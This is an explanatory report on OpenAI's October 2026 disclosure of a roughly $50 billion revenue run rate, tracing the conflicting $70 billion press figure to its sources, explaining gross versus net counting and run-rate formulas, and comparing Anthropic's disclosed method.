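# OpenAI's $50 billion revenue run rate of October 2026 and how to judge it

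## What OpenAI told investors, and the terms needed to follow it

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for ChatGPT. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so the public learns about its income mostly from press reports of figures it gives investors. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that documents OpenAI had given its investors showed annualized revenue of close to $50 billion at the end of September. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

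This made news because several outlets had reported a run rate near $70 billion in late September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* summarized the FT's finding as a shortfall of about $20 billion from what investors had believed.

The FT attributed the gap to different ways of counting revenue. It said the $70 billion figure came from "attempts by OpenAI’s own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). Anthropic's revenue includes cloud companies' sales of its models. OpenAI counts such sales differently, so anyone comparing the two companies had to add to OpenAI's figure first. On this account, the two figures describe the same business at the same date, and the gap does not reflect a loss of customers.

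Unnamed sources confirmed the figure within hours. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story on the Utah news site KSL, attributes the figure to a person familiar with the matter, who also said the gap was mainly due to the comparison with Anthropic. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### The growth figures in the same presentation

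A person who spoke to CNBC confirmed the $50 billion and gave two growth rates from OpenAI's presentation to investors. The total run rate grew 77% during the third quarter (July to September), and the run rate for enterprise sales, meaning sales to companies and other organizations, grew 107%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

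Press accounts differ on the period over which the run rate grew 77%. The figure is consistent with growth within the quarter, which would put the run rate at about $28 billion at the end of June ($50 billion divided by 1.77; own calculation, taking "close to $50 billion" as $50 billion). *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, presents both percentages as growth on the year before. But the research institute Epoch AI puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025, and 77% growth from there would give only $23 billion.

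The article by 鲍 also reports, from OpenAI's documents, a run rate of about $30 billion at the end of July, whereas earlier press reports put it at about $40 billion. If the lower figure is right, the run rate rose by perhaps $2 billion in July and then by about $20 billion in August and September. That is uneven even for a company growing this fast, and it is a reason to ask what was counted at each date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate then stayed the same for two months.

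### The two companies

ChatGPT subscriptions are OpenAI's oldest large source of income. The company also sells access to its models to software developers and businesses, who build them into their own products and pay by usage. Advertising is the newest source. Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue* reported that the company planned to show advertisements in ChatGPT to some US users. By August 2026, advertising had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. That is about a fiftieth of the $50 billion run rate.

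Business customers account for a growing share of OpenAI's revenue. In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* cited OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that enterprise customers generated 40% of revenue and that the enterprise business was on course to match the consumer business by the end of the year. Sacra later put the enterprise share above half and counted 20 million weekly users of OpenAI's coding and work products.

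These shares allow a rough estimate of how much the rest of the company, the consumer side, grew in the third quarter. If the investor figures are sound, the total run rate grew by 77% and the enterprise run rate by 107%. The consumer side then grew by 47% if enterprise made up half of the run rate at the end of June, or by 57% if it made up Friar's 40% (own calculations). The enterprise share at the end of September would be somewhere between 47% and 58%.

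Anthropic makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI, it sells subscriptions and paid use to developers and businesses, both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The Next Web attributes Anthropic's growth in early 2026 largely to demand for its coding tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in October 2026 and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had filed its paperwork confidentially in June, so its accounts were available to the regulator but not to the public. Observers had expected it to list in the autumn, but OpenAI delayed the listing, and Gizmodo reported in September that most now expected it in 2027. Anthropic was further along, and Hürriyet Daily News gave November as the date of its listing.

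### Revenue, run rate and profit

To see how the terms differ, suppose a company sells a translation program. Its customers pay $1.0 million in January, and that amount grows by $0.1 million each month, reaching $2.1 million in December.

Its revenue for the year is the sum of the twelve months' revenue, $18.6 million. Its run rate at the end of December is December's revenue times twelve, $25.2 million. That is what the company would take in over the next year if every month were like December. A growing company's run rate is always higher than its revenue for the past year, and faster growth widens the gap.

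Profit is revenue minus costs. If the translation company spent $20.0 million over the year, it lost $1.4 million. A revenue run rate, however large, doesn't show this because it leaves out costs.

OpenAI's 2025 figures show how widely a company's run rate, annual revenue and loss can differ, even when each is accurate. According to Oninvest's summary of the FT's reporting on the audited accounts, revenue was about $13 billion for the year and had reached about $2 billion a month by the end of it. Multiplying that last month by twelve gives a run rate of about $24 billion, nearly double the year's revenue (own calculation). Expenses were $34 billion, about $21 billion more than revenue.

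In 2026, OpenAI's run rate was again higher than its expected revenue for the year, though the gap was narrower. According to Gizmodo, Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI expected to take in about $40 billion over the whole year, less than the run rate it gave investors for the end of that month. The two figures are consistent because OpenAI took in less per month earlier in the year.

### Gross and net counting

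Suppose the translation company makes some of its December sales through a cloud partner, a larger firm that offers the program to its own customers and keeps a cut. Customers pay the partner $1.0 million, and the partner keeps $0.2 million and passes on $0.8 million. The other $1.1 million of December sales are still direct.

Under gross counting, the company records the full price customers paid and shows the partner's cut as an expense. Under net counting, it records only its own share.

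| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| December revenue | $2.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Run rate (December times twelve) | $25.2 million | $22.8 million |
| Revenue for the year | $18.6 million | $18.4 million |
| Costs for the year | $20.0 million | $19.8 million |
| Loss for the year | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

The loss is the same in both columns because the $0.2 million goes to the partner either way. Revenue for the year changes little. The run rate changes most, because multiplying December's revenue by twelve also multiplies the partner's share by twelve. The choice between gross and net therefore matters most for the kind of figure that OpenAI and Anthropic give investors.

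Mills (2026) writes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both companies comply with American accounting rules. According to the article, Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers in full, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. KSL instead reports that OpenAI excludes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google from its revenue. The size of any correction depends on which of these two practices OpenAI follows.

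OpenAI has long counted only its own share of the revenue when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion, about 5% of it came from its share of Microsoft's sales of the models to customers of the Azure cloud service, according to The Information, a technology news site. That is roughly $170 million a year (own calculation). The rest of what Azure customers paid for the models counted as Microsoft's revenue.

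### Why outsiders cared

Companies listed on American exchanges must publish accounts every quarter. OpenAI is private and has no such duty, so a figure that it gave investors, and that they passed to a reporter, served in place of a quarterly report. The FT, as 鲍 paraphrases it, regards the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important single measure of demand for AI in the world. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) likewise describes OpenAI's figures as key to understanding demand for the most advanced models.

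Chipmakers and cloud companies are spending enormous sums on computing capacity because they expect AI developers to rent it for years. The developers can pay the rent with investors' money for a while, but eventually the money has to come from customers. OpenAI's revenue is one of the few signs outsiders have that customers are paying. Hürriyet Daily News adds that the figures help to justify both the spending on data centers and the rise in AI shares. This explains how a newspaper report about an unlisted company could contribute to a fall in the Nasdaq index on the same day, which Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) puts at 1.25%.

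Researchers use run rates too. Epoch AI used them to trace OpenAI's growth from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, or 3.2 times a year, and concluded that the company was on track to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, which it did. In this case, run rates gave a usable trend for one company over a couple of years.

Accounting aside, the run rate is an imperfect gauge of demand because revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices have been falling fast. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, Terra, by 80%. After such a cut, customers have to buy five times as much for revenue from that model to stay the same. Use can therefore rise steeply while the run rate stays flat, so revenue only partly shows how much AI people are using.

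The more common complaint is about multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, as run rates often do, which KSL notes analysts consider sometimes misleading. Mills expects investors in listed companies to prefer actual revenue and thinks run rates suit young startups far better. OpenAI was an awkward case because it reported like a startup while negotiating a private funding round that, according to the FT, could value it at roughly $1.4 trillion. A company in such talks has a strong incentive to present its growth favorably. That doesn't make the $50 billion figure wrong, but it is a reason to check how OpenAI defined it.

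A reader who meets a figure of this kind can put these questions to it, roughly in this order:

1. Who produced the number, and for whom? OpenAI's own documents and an investor's estimate deserve different degrees of trust.
2. Which period's revenue does the run rate scale up, and does the result fit the revenue that the company has recorded for past quarters?
3. When a cloud partner makes the sale, does the company count the full price, its own share or nothing?
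4. If two figures differ, is the proposed explanation large enough to cover the difference, in this case $20 billion?
5. How does the company compare with its rival once both count in the same way?
6. What growth would OpenAI need to reach the $70 billion that it told investors to expect by the end of the year?
7. How does the revenue compare with the company's losses, with what it has promised to pay for computing capacity, and with the price investors put on it?
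8. How much of a fall in share prices can the news about revenue explain?

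## Tracing the two figures to their sources

OpenAI's run rate reached the public through investors, then reporters, then outlets that repeated the first reports. Checking a number like this means tracing it back through these steps and noting who told whom, and in what words. The exact words matter because small changes add up. A later article can report a growth rate as a dollar amount, or an investor's estimate as a company's statement.

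### The first reports, 29 September

The figure of almost $70 billion appeared on the morning of 29 September 2026. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributed it to "sources familiar with the financials". That description would fit people at OpenAI, its investors and their advisers. They could have read the number in a document or heard it from someone else. Mills called the figure both annual recurring revenue and annualized revenue run rate, and did not mention any adjustment for sales through cloud partners.

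Mills also said that the run rate had risen more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, that revenue from business customers had risen more than 100%, and that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the quarter than in all of 2025.

Reuters also reported a run rate approaching $70 billion. According to its report, as KSL later repeated it, OpenAI had indicated the number to investors at an event. The Axios article did not include this detail.

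Other outlets then repeated the figure. About three hours after Axios published, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) opened with the 70% growth, called it "a recent update" and linked it to OpenAI's developer network, which Mills had not mentioned. According to Dina, The Next Web reported the $70 billion on 1 October and credited Axios. Neither article is independent evidence for the figure, but readers of The Next Web could trace it to the original report.

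Some articles give $68 billion instead of $70 billion, but they refer to the same report and round it differently. Others date the report to August, when the press was giving a much lower figure. Dina writes that Bloomberg and The Information had reported a run rate above $40 billion as of mid-August. A reader who took these versions for separate measurements would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's revenue jumped in August and collapsed by October.

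### The reports of 8 October

After the FT published its report, CNBC, CNN, Axios, Reuters and The Information published their own accounts the same day, citing unnamed people. Nobody in these accounts disputed the $50 billion, but they differ on where the $70 billion came from. CNBC's source is not quoted on that question.

| Outlet | Whom or what it cited | Where the $70 billion came from |
|---|---|---|
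| FT | Documents for investors | OpenAI's own investors, who were trying to compare it with Anthropic |
| CNN | A source familiar with the documents | Not from OpenAI |
| Axios | Unnamed sources | Information that investors received, "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method |
| Reuters | One unnamed person, and earlier press reports | OpenAI, at a separate event for investors |
| The Information | One person with knowledge of the communications | One investor's estimate, after Sarah Friar gave a growth rate |

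Grossing up a revenue figure here means adding the cloud partners' share of sales to it, so that the figure is on a gross basis.

### Where the accounts conflict

The most direct contradiction is between Reuters, which reported that OpenAI had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors, and CNN, whose source denied that it came from OpenAI. To support its version, the Reuters article on KSL cites a person who spoke to Reuters on 8 October and described the new figure as a drop from what OpenAI had signaled earlier. For the separate event, the article refers to previous reports by Reuters and other media. It doesn't name the speaker at the event or quote them.

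"Indicated" and "signaled" can describe a figure that was implied rather than stated. Suppose Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told investors that the run rate had grown 70%, and they had the $40 billion from August in mind. A listener could conclude that OpenAI had indicated nearly $70 billion, though nobody from the company had stated that number. Reuters and The Information would then be describing the same occasion, and CNN's source would be technically right. This would reconcile the three accounts, but none of the outlets has reported that it happened this way.

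Axios's second article is equally vague about who produced the $70 billion figure. Mills writes that it rested on information shared with investors, but doesn't say who shared it. The sources said that investors wanted a figure on Anthropic's basis, and that someone had grossed up OpenAI's revenue to provide one. OpenAI could have done that at the investors' request, or an investor could have done it alone, as the FT reports.

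The FT and The Information both attribute the estimate to investors, but they describe different calculations. According to the FT, investors wanted a comparison with Anthropic, which would mean grossing up OpenAI's revenue. According to The Information, as Dina relays it, a single investor made an estimate after hearing Friar's growth rate, presumably by applying that rate to an older figure. Grossing up gives a different measure of the same sales, while applying a growth rate can give a wrong figure, for instance if the starting date is wrong. Adding 70% to the $40 billion reported for mid-August gives $68 billion (own calculation), but Friar's 70% ran from the end of June. An investor may also have combined the two methods.

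Mills's September report gave growth rates of "more than 70%" for the whole company and more than 100% for business customers. The presentation that CNBC's source described in October gave 77% and 107%. These rates are close enough to suggest that Axios's sources had OpenAI's own growth rates, or something near them, and that the problem was the dollar amount. That slightly favors The Information's account, but it does not rule out grossing up, because a grossed-up run rate could have grown at much the same pace.

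In the most detailed account, The Information's source said that Friar's 70% covered the period from the end of June to the end of September. Axios published on 29 September, a day before that period ended. If her statement led to the estimate behind the Axios report, either she included a forecast for the last days of the month, or the source was describing her words from memory and rounded the dates.

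### Percentages without dollars

Friar had a habit of giving growth rates without saying what they applied to, which makes The Information's account easier to believe. At the end of July she told employees that OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue for the month "had already exceeded the total for the second quarter", in the words of Quartz (2026), which took the remark from CNBC, whose reporters had reviewed a partial transcript. Taken literally, the statement is almost uninformative, because OpenAI recorded $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter and any annualized figure in the tens of billions exceeds that. She probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter, which would be striking, but the published wording doesn't make this clear.

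In early September, Friar said at a Goldman Sachs conference that the run rate had grown 20% from June to July and that the enterprise part had grown 32%, according to 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, a Wallstreetcn article that also relies on CNBC. Converting the 20% growth into dollars required an accurate June figure, which wasn't public at the time. OpenAI's later figures for investors imply about $28 billion at the end of June. Growth of 20% from there gives roughly $34 billion for July (own calculation), but the documents behind the FT's report put July at about $30 billion. The two July figures may refer to slightly different periods or count different sales.

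Her remarks to a shareholders' meeting before the $70 billion reports did come with a dollar figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, citing a person who attended, put the run rate at $40 billion. Investors who later heard a growth rate of 70% therefore had a well-known number to apply it to.

### What OpenAI said on the record

OpenAI did not publicly correct the Axios report for nine days after it appeared. Dina, citing The Information, writes that the company did not dispute the earlier figures. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters on 8 October and declined to comment to Bloomberg, which reported on the company's year-end target the next day.

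A company's silence about a press report is weak evidence of whether the report is true. OpenAI was raising money, and a figure that was too high did it no obvious harm. Correcting the $70 billion figure would also have meant publishing the real number, or at least prompting questions about it.

OpenAI repeated the figure to investors on Tuesday, 10 November, on a call about its third-quarter results, saying it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the call, citing Bloomberg. The speakers included Friar, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a product leader, Thibault Sottiaux. OpenAI again declined to comment to Bloomberg.

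Friar gave the figure on the record in an interview the same day. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 covered the interview in *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), using text from the news service Cailian Press. According to the article, Friar said third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, and annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion. The article includes no comment from her on the $70 billion.

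This is a better source than an anonymous one, but the article does not name the outlet that interviewed Friar, and it gives her words in Chinese translation. Friar also said that enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter, that consumer revenue had grown 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. Those three statements imply total growth of 50% (own calculation), in line with the "nearly 50%" she gave for the company as a whole. Because the numbers are consistent, they were probably translated correctly, though the figures Friar gave could still be wrong.

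### Weighing the sources

The $50 billion figure is much better supported than the $70 billion one. Its sources are a named executive, the November call and the documents behind the FT's report. The $70 billion figure comes only from unnamed people, and none of the accounts of 8 October cites a document that contains it.

All the support for the $50 billion figure comes from OpenAI. When an anonymous person "confirms" it to Reuters or CNBC, they confirm only that OpenAI gave investors that figure. More confirmations of this kind would not show whether customers were paying at that rate. Recorded revenue is a better test. Dina reports that The Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin saw documents on the third-quarter results, so for that quarter there is something other than a run rate to check.

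OpenAI and new investors also stood to gain from different figures. At the $1.4 trillion valuation under discussion in October, new investors would be paying 20 times a run rate of $70 billion, or 28 times a run rate of $50 billion (own calculations). The higher figure made the price look more reasonable, which suited OpenAI and its existing shareholders. Investors still negotiating the price had reason to prefer the lower one. By November the valuation in the talks had fallen to $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The lower run rate may have contributed to the drop, but the price in a funding round depends on many other things.

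The $50 billion figure is easier to believe because OpenAI was raising money and still gave the less flattering of the two numbers. The fundraising doesn't lend the same support to the accounts of where the $70 billion came from. Once the gap was public, OpenAI had good reason to want the larger number to have come from someone else, and the CNN and FT accounts both suggest that it did. CNN's source may have been truthful, but without a name or an employer, a reader can't tell whether the denial came from a bystander or from someone protecting the company.

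Axios and Reuters also had an interest in how the difference was explained. Both had reported the $70 billion figure, and saying that it used a different accounting basis was less embarrassing than saying it was wrong. Their explanation may still be correct, and the FT gave much the same one.

OpenAI itself is somewhat unlikely to have produced a grossed-up figure. In April, its chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating a $30 billion run rate by $8 billion through gross counting, according to The Next Web, so using the same method five months later would have been awkward for OpenAI. But companies often prepare extra figures when investors ask for them. Investors had a reason to ask, because on 3 September Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned that Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion were not a clean comparison.

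Repetition by other newspapers should not count as evidence for or against either figure. On 9 October, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) said below its headline that OpenAI had "previously indicated" annualized revenue of $70 billion for September. This is the Reuters version, but it omits the word "approaching" and does not mention that other outlets had contradicted it. Someone who read only the headlines that week could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had retracted its number.

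The evidence best fits the explanation that an investor made the estimate based on things OpenAI had said. It does not show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the estimate, helped with it or was content to let it circulate.

### What the law asks of private and listed companies

The answer could also matter legally, because American law treats a company's own statements to investors differently from other people's estimates.

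The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in 2000. It requires a company listed on an American exchange that deliberately gives important financial news to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, to publish the news at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly, generally within 24 hours. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential.

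Regulation FD does not apply to private companies such as OpenAI, so Friar could give one group of investors a growth rate and another a dollar amount without disclosing either figure to the public.

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, does apply to shares in private companies. It forbids anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities, to misstate an important fact or leave out a fact that listeners need in order not to be misled. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraud. According to the SEC, Theranos had told investors it would generate more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but it took in little more than $100,000.

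Under these rules, OpenAI could show investors a grossed-up $70 billion if it explained what it had added. Presenting that figure as its own revenue to people deciding whether to buy shares would be much riskier. An outside investor's estimate is generally that investor's responsibility, unless the company helped prepare it or endorsed it.

The law may also help explain the nine days of silence. Under the anti-fraud rules, companies generally have no duty to correct other people's mistakes in the press. The New York Stock Exchange expects its listed companies to deny or clarify false rumors promptly, but OpenAI was not listed on any exchange. It had filed confidentially for a public offering, and companies that have done so tend to say little in public because American law restricts promoting shares before a sale. OpenAI's lawyers may well have advised against commenting on revenue at all,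 whichever figure was right.

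## Finding out what a run rate multiplies

OpenAI calculated its $50 billion run rate by multiplying revenue from a shorter period, so judging the figure requires knowing which period it used. A run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates its run rate.

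Companies commonly use one of four formulas:

- one quarter's revenue times four
- one month's revenue times twelve
- one day's revenue times 365
- the yearly value of current subscriptions, plus recent paid use scaled up to a year

The mixed formula suits AI developers because some of their customers pay a fixed fee and others pay for what they use.

Even the length of the month affects a run rate. If a business earns the same amount every day, multiplying January's revenue by twelve gives 372 days of sales, while multiplying a 28-day February's gives 336. The January run rate would be about 11% higher (own calculation).

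### OpenAI's and Anthropic's formulas

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI uses the mixed formula. As Landymore (2026) paraphrases the report in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a period such as a month or a quarter and adds an estimate of a year's paid use, based on recent data.

In that description, "recent" could mean a week or three months. The estimate could be last month's use times twelve, or it could include growth that OpenAI expects, which would make the run rate partly a forecast. It is also unclear where advertising belongs, since advertisers neither subscribe to ChatGPT nor pay based on how much they use it.

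Anthropic has published its run rate formula in its prospectus, the document a company files with the regulator and gives to investors before selling shares to the public. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times one month of subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The result was about $81 billion at the end of October.

Using 28 days avoids the calendar problem. Every 28-day period contains four of each weekday, so variation in the number of weekends doesn't affect the figure, and 13 such periods make 364 days.

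Anthropic also seems to have kept the same formula. On 31 May, five months before the prospectus appeared, Willison (2026) quoted Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had obtained an identical definition from an unnamed person. If the definition did stay the same, Anthropic's run rates from May and October are comparable.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's figures are comparable with OpenAI's. In August, Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's $47 billion for May with OpenAI's $40 billion and cautioned that the companies might calculate them differently. The later description of OpenAI's formula suggests that the methods are similar, but OpenAI has not published the length of the period whose revenue it multiplies.

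### One company, four run rates

The translation company from the earlier example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Its monthly revenue grew by $0.1 million each month and reached $2.1 million in December. Suppose half comes from subscriptions and half from paid use.

A second hypothetical company has the same December revenue and mix, but its revenue has been growing by 20% a month. That is close to OpenAI's pace in the third quarter, when its run rate grew by 77%, or about 21% a month.

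| Formula | Steady growth | Fast growth | What $1 of one-off sales adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter times four | $24.0 million | $21.2 million | $4 |
| Last month times twelve | $25.2 million | $25.2 million | $12 |
| Subscriptions at yearly value, plus 28 days of paid use times 13 | $25.5 million | $26.4 million | $13, if the sale is paid use |
| Last day times 365 | $25.8 million | $27.6 million | $365 |
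| For comparison: revenue of the past year | $18.6 million | $11.2 million | $1 |

These figures are this report's own calculations. They assume months of equal length and smooth growth within each month, and they value subscriptions using the number active on the last day of December.

The highest run rate is about 8% above the lowest for the steady company and 30% above it for the fast-growing one. The gap is wider for the fast-growing company because the quarterly figure includes October, when the company was much smaller, while the last-day figure covers only the day when it was largest.

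Annual recurring revenue (ARR), strictly defined, includes only subscriptions, so it would be far lower than any of these run rates, at $12.9 million for the steady company and $13.8 million for the fast-growing one. The press often uses "ARR" and "run rate" interchangeably, although the two figures, strictly defined, can differ by half.

The example also helps check OpenAI's figure. OpenAI recorded $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, as Dina reports, and four times that is $40 billion. The $50 billion run rate is 25% higher, and the fast-growing company's mixed figure in the table is also 25% above its quarterly one. So the $50 billion is consistent with the recorded revenue if OpenAI grew at roughly the pace it gave investors.

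Anthropic's figures pass the same check, though its growth is slower. Its third-quarter revenue times four is $67.8 billion. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion for the end of September, which is 5% higher, close to the steady company's gap of 6%. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* put the run rate at just above $65 billion at the end of July, so it grew by 4% or 5% a month in August and September (own calculation).

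OpenAI's fourth-quarter results will provide a further test. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and if it stays there through December, recorded revenue for the quarter should be about $12.5 billion. A much lower number would suggest that the formula overstates revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives OpenAI's projection for the whole of 2026 as about $35 billion. Subtracting $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, $10 billion for the third and $6.7 billion for the second would leave $5.8 billion for the first, which is plausible for a growing company (own calculation).

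### Why paid use may not recur

A yearly subscriber has committed to twelve months of payments, and a monthly subscriber keeps paying until they cancel, but a customer who pays by use has made no commitment. A software firm that pays by use can often switch to a rival's model the same day, or spend less by running fewer tasks. Multiplying a month of its spending by twelve or thirteen assumes that it will keep spending at that rate all year.

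Willison (2026) relayed an extreme case from Axios on 29 May. An AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had not set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. If all of that fell within a 28-day window, Anthropic's formula would add $6.5 billion to its run rate, about 14% of the $47 billion the company passed in May (own calculation), even though the client presumably set limits soon afterwards. The story comes from one anonymous consultant and may be exaggerated, but a much smaller mistake would distort the figure in the same way.

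A model launch can cause both temporary and lasting increases in the run rate. Developers try a new model on their old tasks and run it alongside the previous one to compare the results, so they pay for more use than they will need later. If the launch falls within the window, the formula annualizes this trial spending as if it would continue all year. Customers who like the model may then move more work to it, and that part of the increase lasts. An outsider can't tell how much of the increase is temporary until the window has moved past the launch.

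AI developers' revenue depends heavily on their newest models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the prospectus that models released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Many customers simply upgrade from older models, so this revenue wouldn't necessarily disappear without new ones. But a developer has to keep releasing models that customers prefer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. The Wall Street Journal's sources similarly attributed OpenAI's stall in October and November to the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

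Price cuts cause a different problem, because the window mixes old and new prices for a few weeks. Suppose the translation company earns $35,000 a day from paid use and halves its price two weeks before the end of the month, and customers use the program as much as before. Multiplying revenue from the last 28 days by 13 gives a run rate of $9.6 million, but a year of the same use at the new price would bring in $6.4 million (own calculation). The run rate is therefore 50% too high, and it would keep falling for two more weeks even if no customer left.

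Anthropic has disclosed that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47% (own calculation). This calculation ignores any extra use that the lower prices attracted, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

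Run rates also depend on the season. Office workers use less AI during holidays, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that the third quarter is weak for paid use. Ehsan notes that Anthropic warns of swings in holiday usage. A run rate taken at the end of December could therefore understate the revenue of a business that sells mainly to companies. One taken in late November could overstate advertising revenue.

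### Advertising on Cyber Monday

In early December, Friar said at an AI industry event that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached a run rate of $3 billion. According to EconoTimes's paraphrase of her remarks, the rate was $2 billion before the holidays, and the jump came with Cyber Monday, 30 November. On Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, American online shops offer large discounts and compete for advertising space.

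If the $3 billion is that Monday's sales multiplied by 365, OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day. The earlier rate of $2 billion works out to $5.5 million a day, so an extra $2.7 million of sales on one day would have added $1 billion to the run rate (own calculations).

EconoTimes does not give the period that Friar scaled up, but it was probably short. For sales over the 28 days ending on Cyber Monday to scale up to $3 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed to sell about $25 million a day from Black Friday, 27 November, through Monday, more than four times the usual amount. This assumes its usual sales before Black Friday (own calculation). If Friar scaled up a single day, or a few days around it, sales would have needed to be only 50% higher than usual.

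Advertisers come back every November, so a year of sales would probably exceed what the business earns at its ordinary pace, but a year includes only one Cyber Monday. The $2 billion is the better guide to a normal month. It is still impressive, since the business had announced its first $1 billion only in late August. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, called that earlier announcement "thirsty", meaning too eager for attention.

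Even if OpenAI had included the full extra $1 billion from the holiday spike in its run rate, that would be only 2% of the $50 billion. But its finance chief was willing to quote a run rate that included an unusually good day, so it is worth asking which days went into the larger figure.

### What the SEC asks of listed companies

The SEC does not prescribe a formula for run rates. In January 2020 it issued guidance on key performance indicators, which are measures outside the standard accounts that companies use to describe their business, such as subscriber numbers or sales per square foot. The guidance applies to the part of a filing where managers discuss the company's results.

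The SEC generally expects a company that includes such a measure to define it clearly and explain how it is calculated. It should also say why the measure is useful to investors and how its managers use it. If the measure depends on estimates or assumptions, the company should consider whether investors would be misled without knowing them. If it changes its method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effect on figures already published. The company also needs reliable internal procedures for producing the number.

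Companies can therefore choose a formula that gives a high figure, as long as they explain it. The guidance interprets existing disclosure rules and doesn't set a standard formula for run rates, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

Anthropic's prospectus, which gives both the formula and several warnings, is an example of the resulting disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) summarizes the warnings that the figure relies on internal data no outside party has verified, is neither GAAP revenue (revenue under American accounting rules) nor a forecast, and may differ materially from actual revenue. Ehsan adds that the run rate can include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies, and that Anthropic expects growth in the run rate to slow, possibly sharply.

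The guidance covers filings with the SEC, so the documents OpenAI gave its investors in the autumn did not have to meet these expectations. If OpenAI's eventual prospectus includes a run rate, investors should finally get a definition of it.

### Whether run rates are worth using

The main objection to run rates is that they present a year of revenue that the company has not earned. The Next Web calls the measure a snapshot and contrasts it with audited annual revenue. The company also chooses when to publish a run rate. If it does so after strong months but not after weak ones, the published figures will be accurate but, taken together, too optimistic. Quarterly accounts avoid this problem because companies publish them on schedule, whether the results are good or bad. Landymore writes that even OpenAI's investors would like a clearer picture than annualized revenue gives them.

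One argument for run rates is that last year's accounts are a poor guide to a company that is growing very fast. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1,382 million to $16,956 million. That was more than its revenue for the entire first half of 2026, which was $16,286 million.

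Even quarterly accounts can lag badly. When the FT published its report on 8 October, the latest known quarterly revenue for OpenAI was $6.7 billion, from the second quarter. Multiplying that by four gives $26.8 billion, little more than half of the $50 billion run rate. The third-quarter results showed a month later that the run rate was much closer to the truth.

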